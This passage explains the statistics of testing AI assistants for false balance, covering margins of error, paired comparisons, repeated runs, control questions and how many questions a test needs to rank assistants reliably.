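With 100 questions and a pass rate near 50 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is 9.8 points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 60 percent. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 385 questions. Splitting the 100 questions equally among four disputes would leave 25 for each, with a margin of nearly 20 points.

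Testing assistants on the same questions makes the comparison only slightly more precise. Suppose one assistant passes 60 of the 100 questions and another passes 50, including 20 that only the first passes and 10 that only the second passes. The difference is 10 points with a margin of error of about 10.6, so it could be due to chance.

Asking each question several times shows how consistent an assistant is, but it is a poor substitute for asking more questions. If repeated runs correlate at 0.6, asking 100 questions three times each provides about as much information as asking 136 separate questions once, and the margin of error shrinks only from 9.8 to 8.4 percentage points. Questions from the same dispute also tend to share positions and sources, so the real margins will be wider than these figures.

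An assistant that showed no false balance on any of 30 settled questions used as controls could still have a true failure rate of nearly 10 percent. With 100 controls and no failures, the upper limit would be about 3 percent.

A test of this size could therefore detect a gap as large as the 40 points between GPT-5 and Copilot in DeepTRACE's count of one-sided answers, but it could not reliably rank assistants that differ by only a few points. Organizers with money left over would learn more by adding questions and researchers than by rerunning the same questions.
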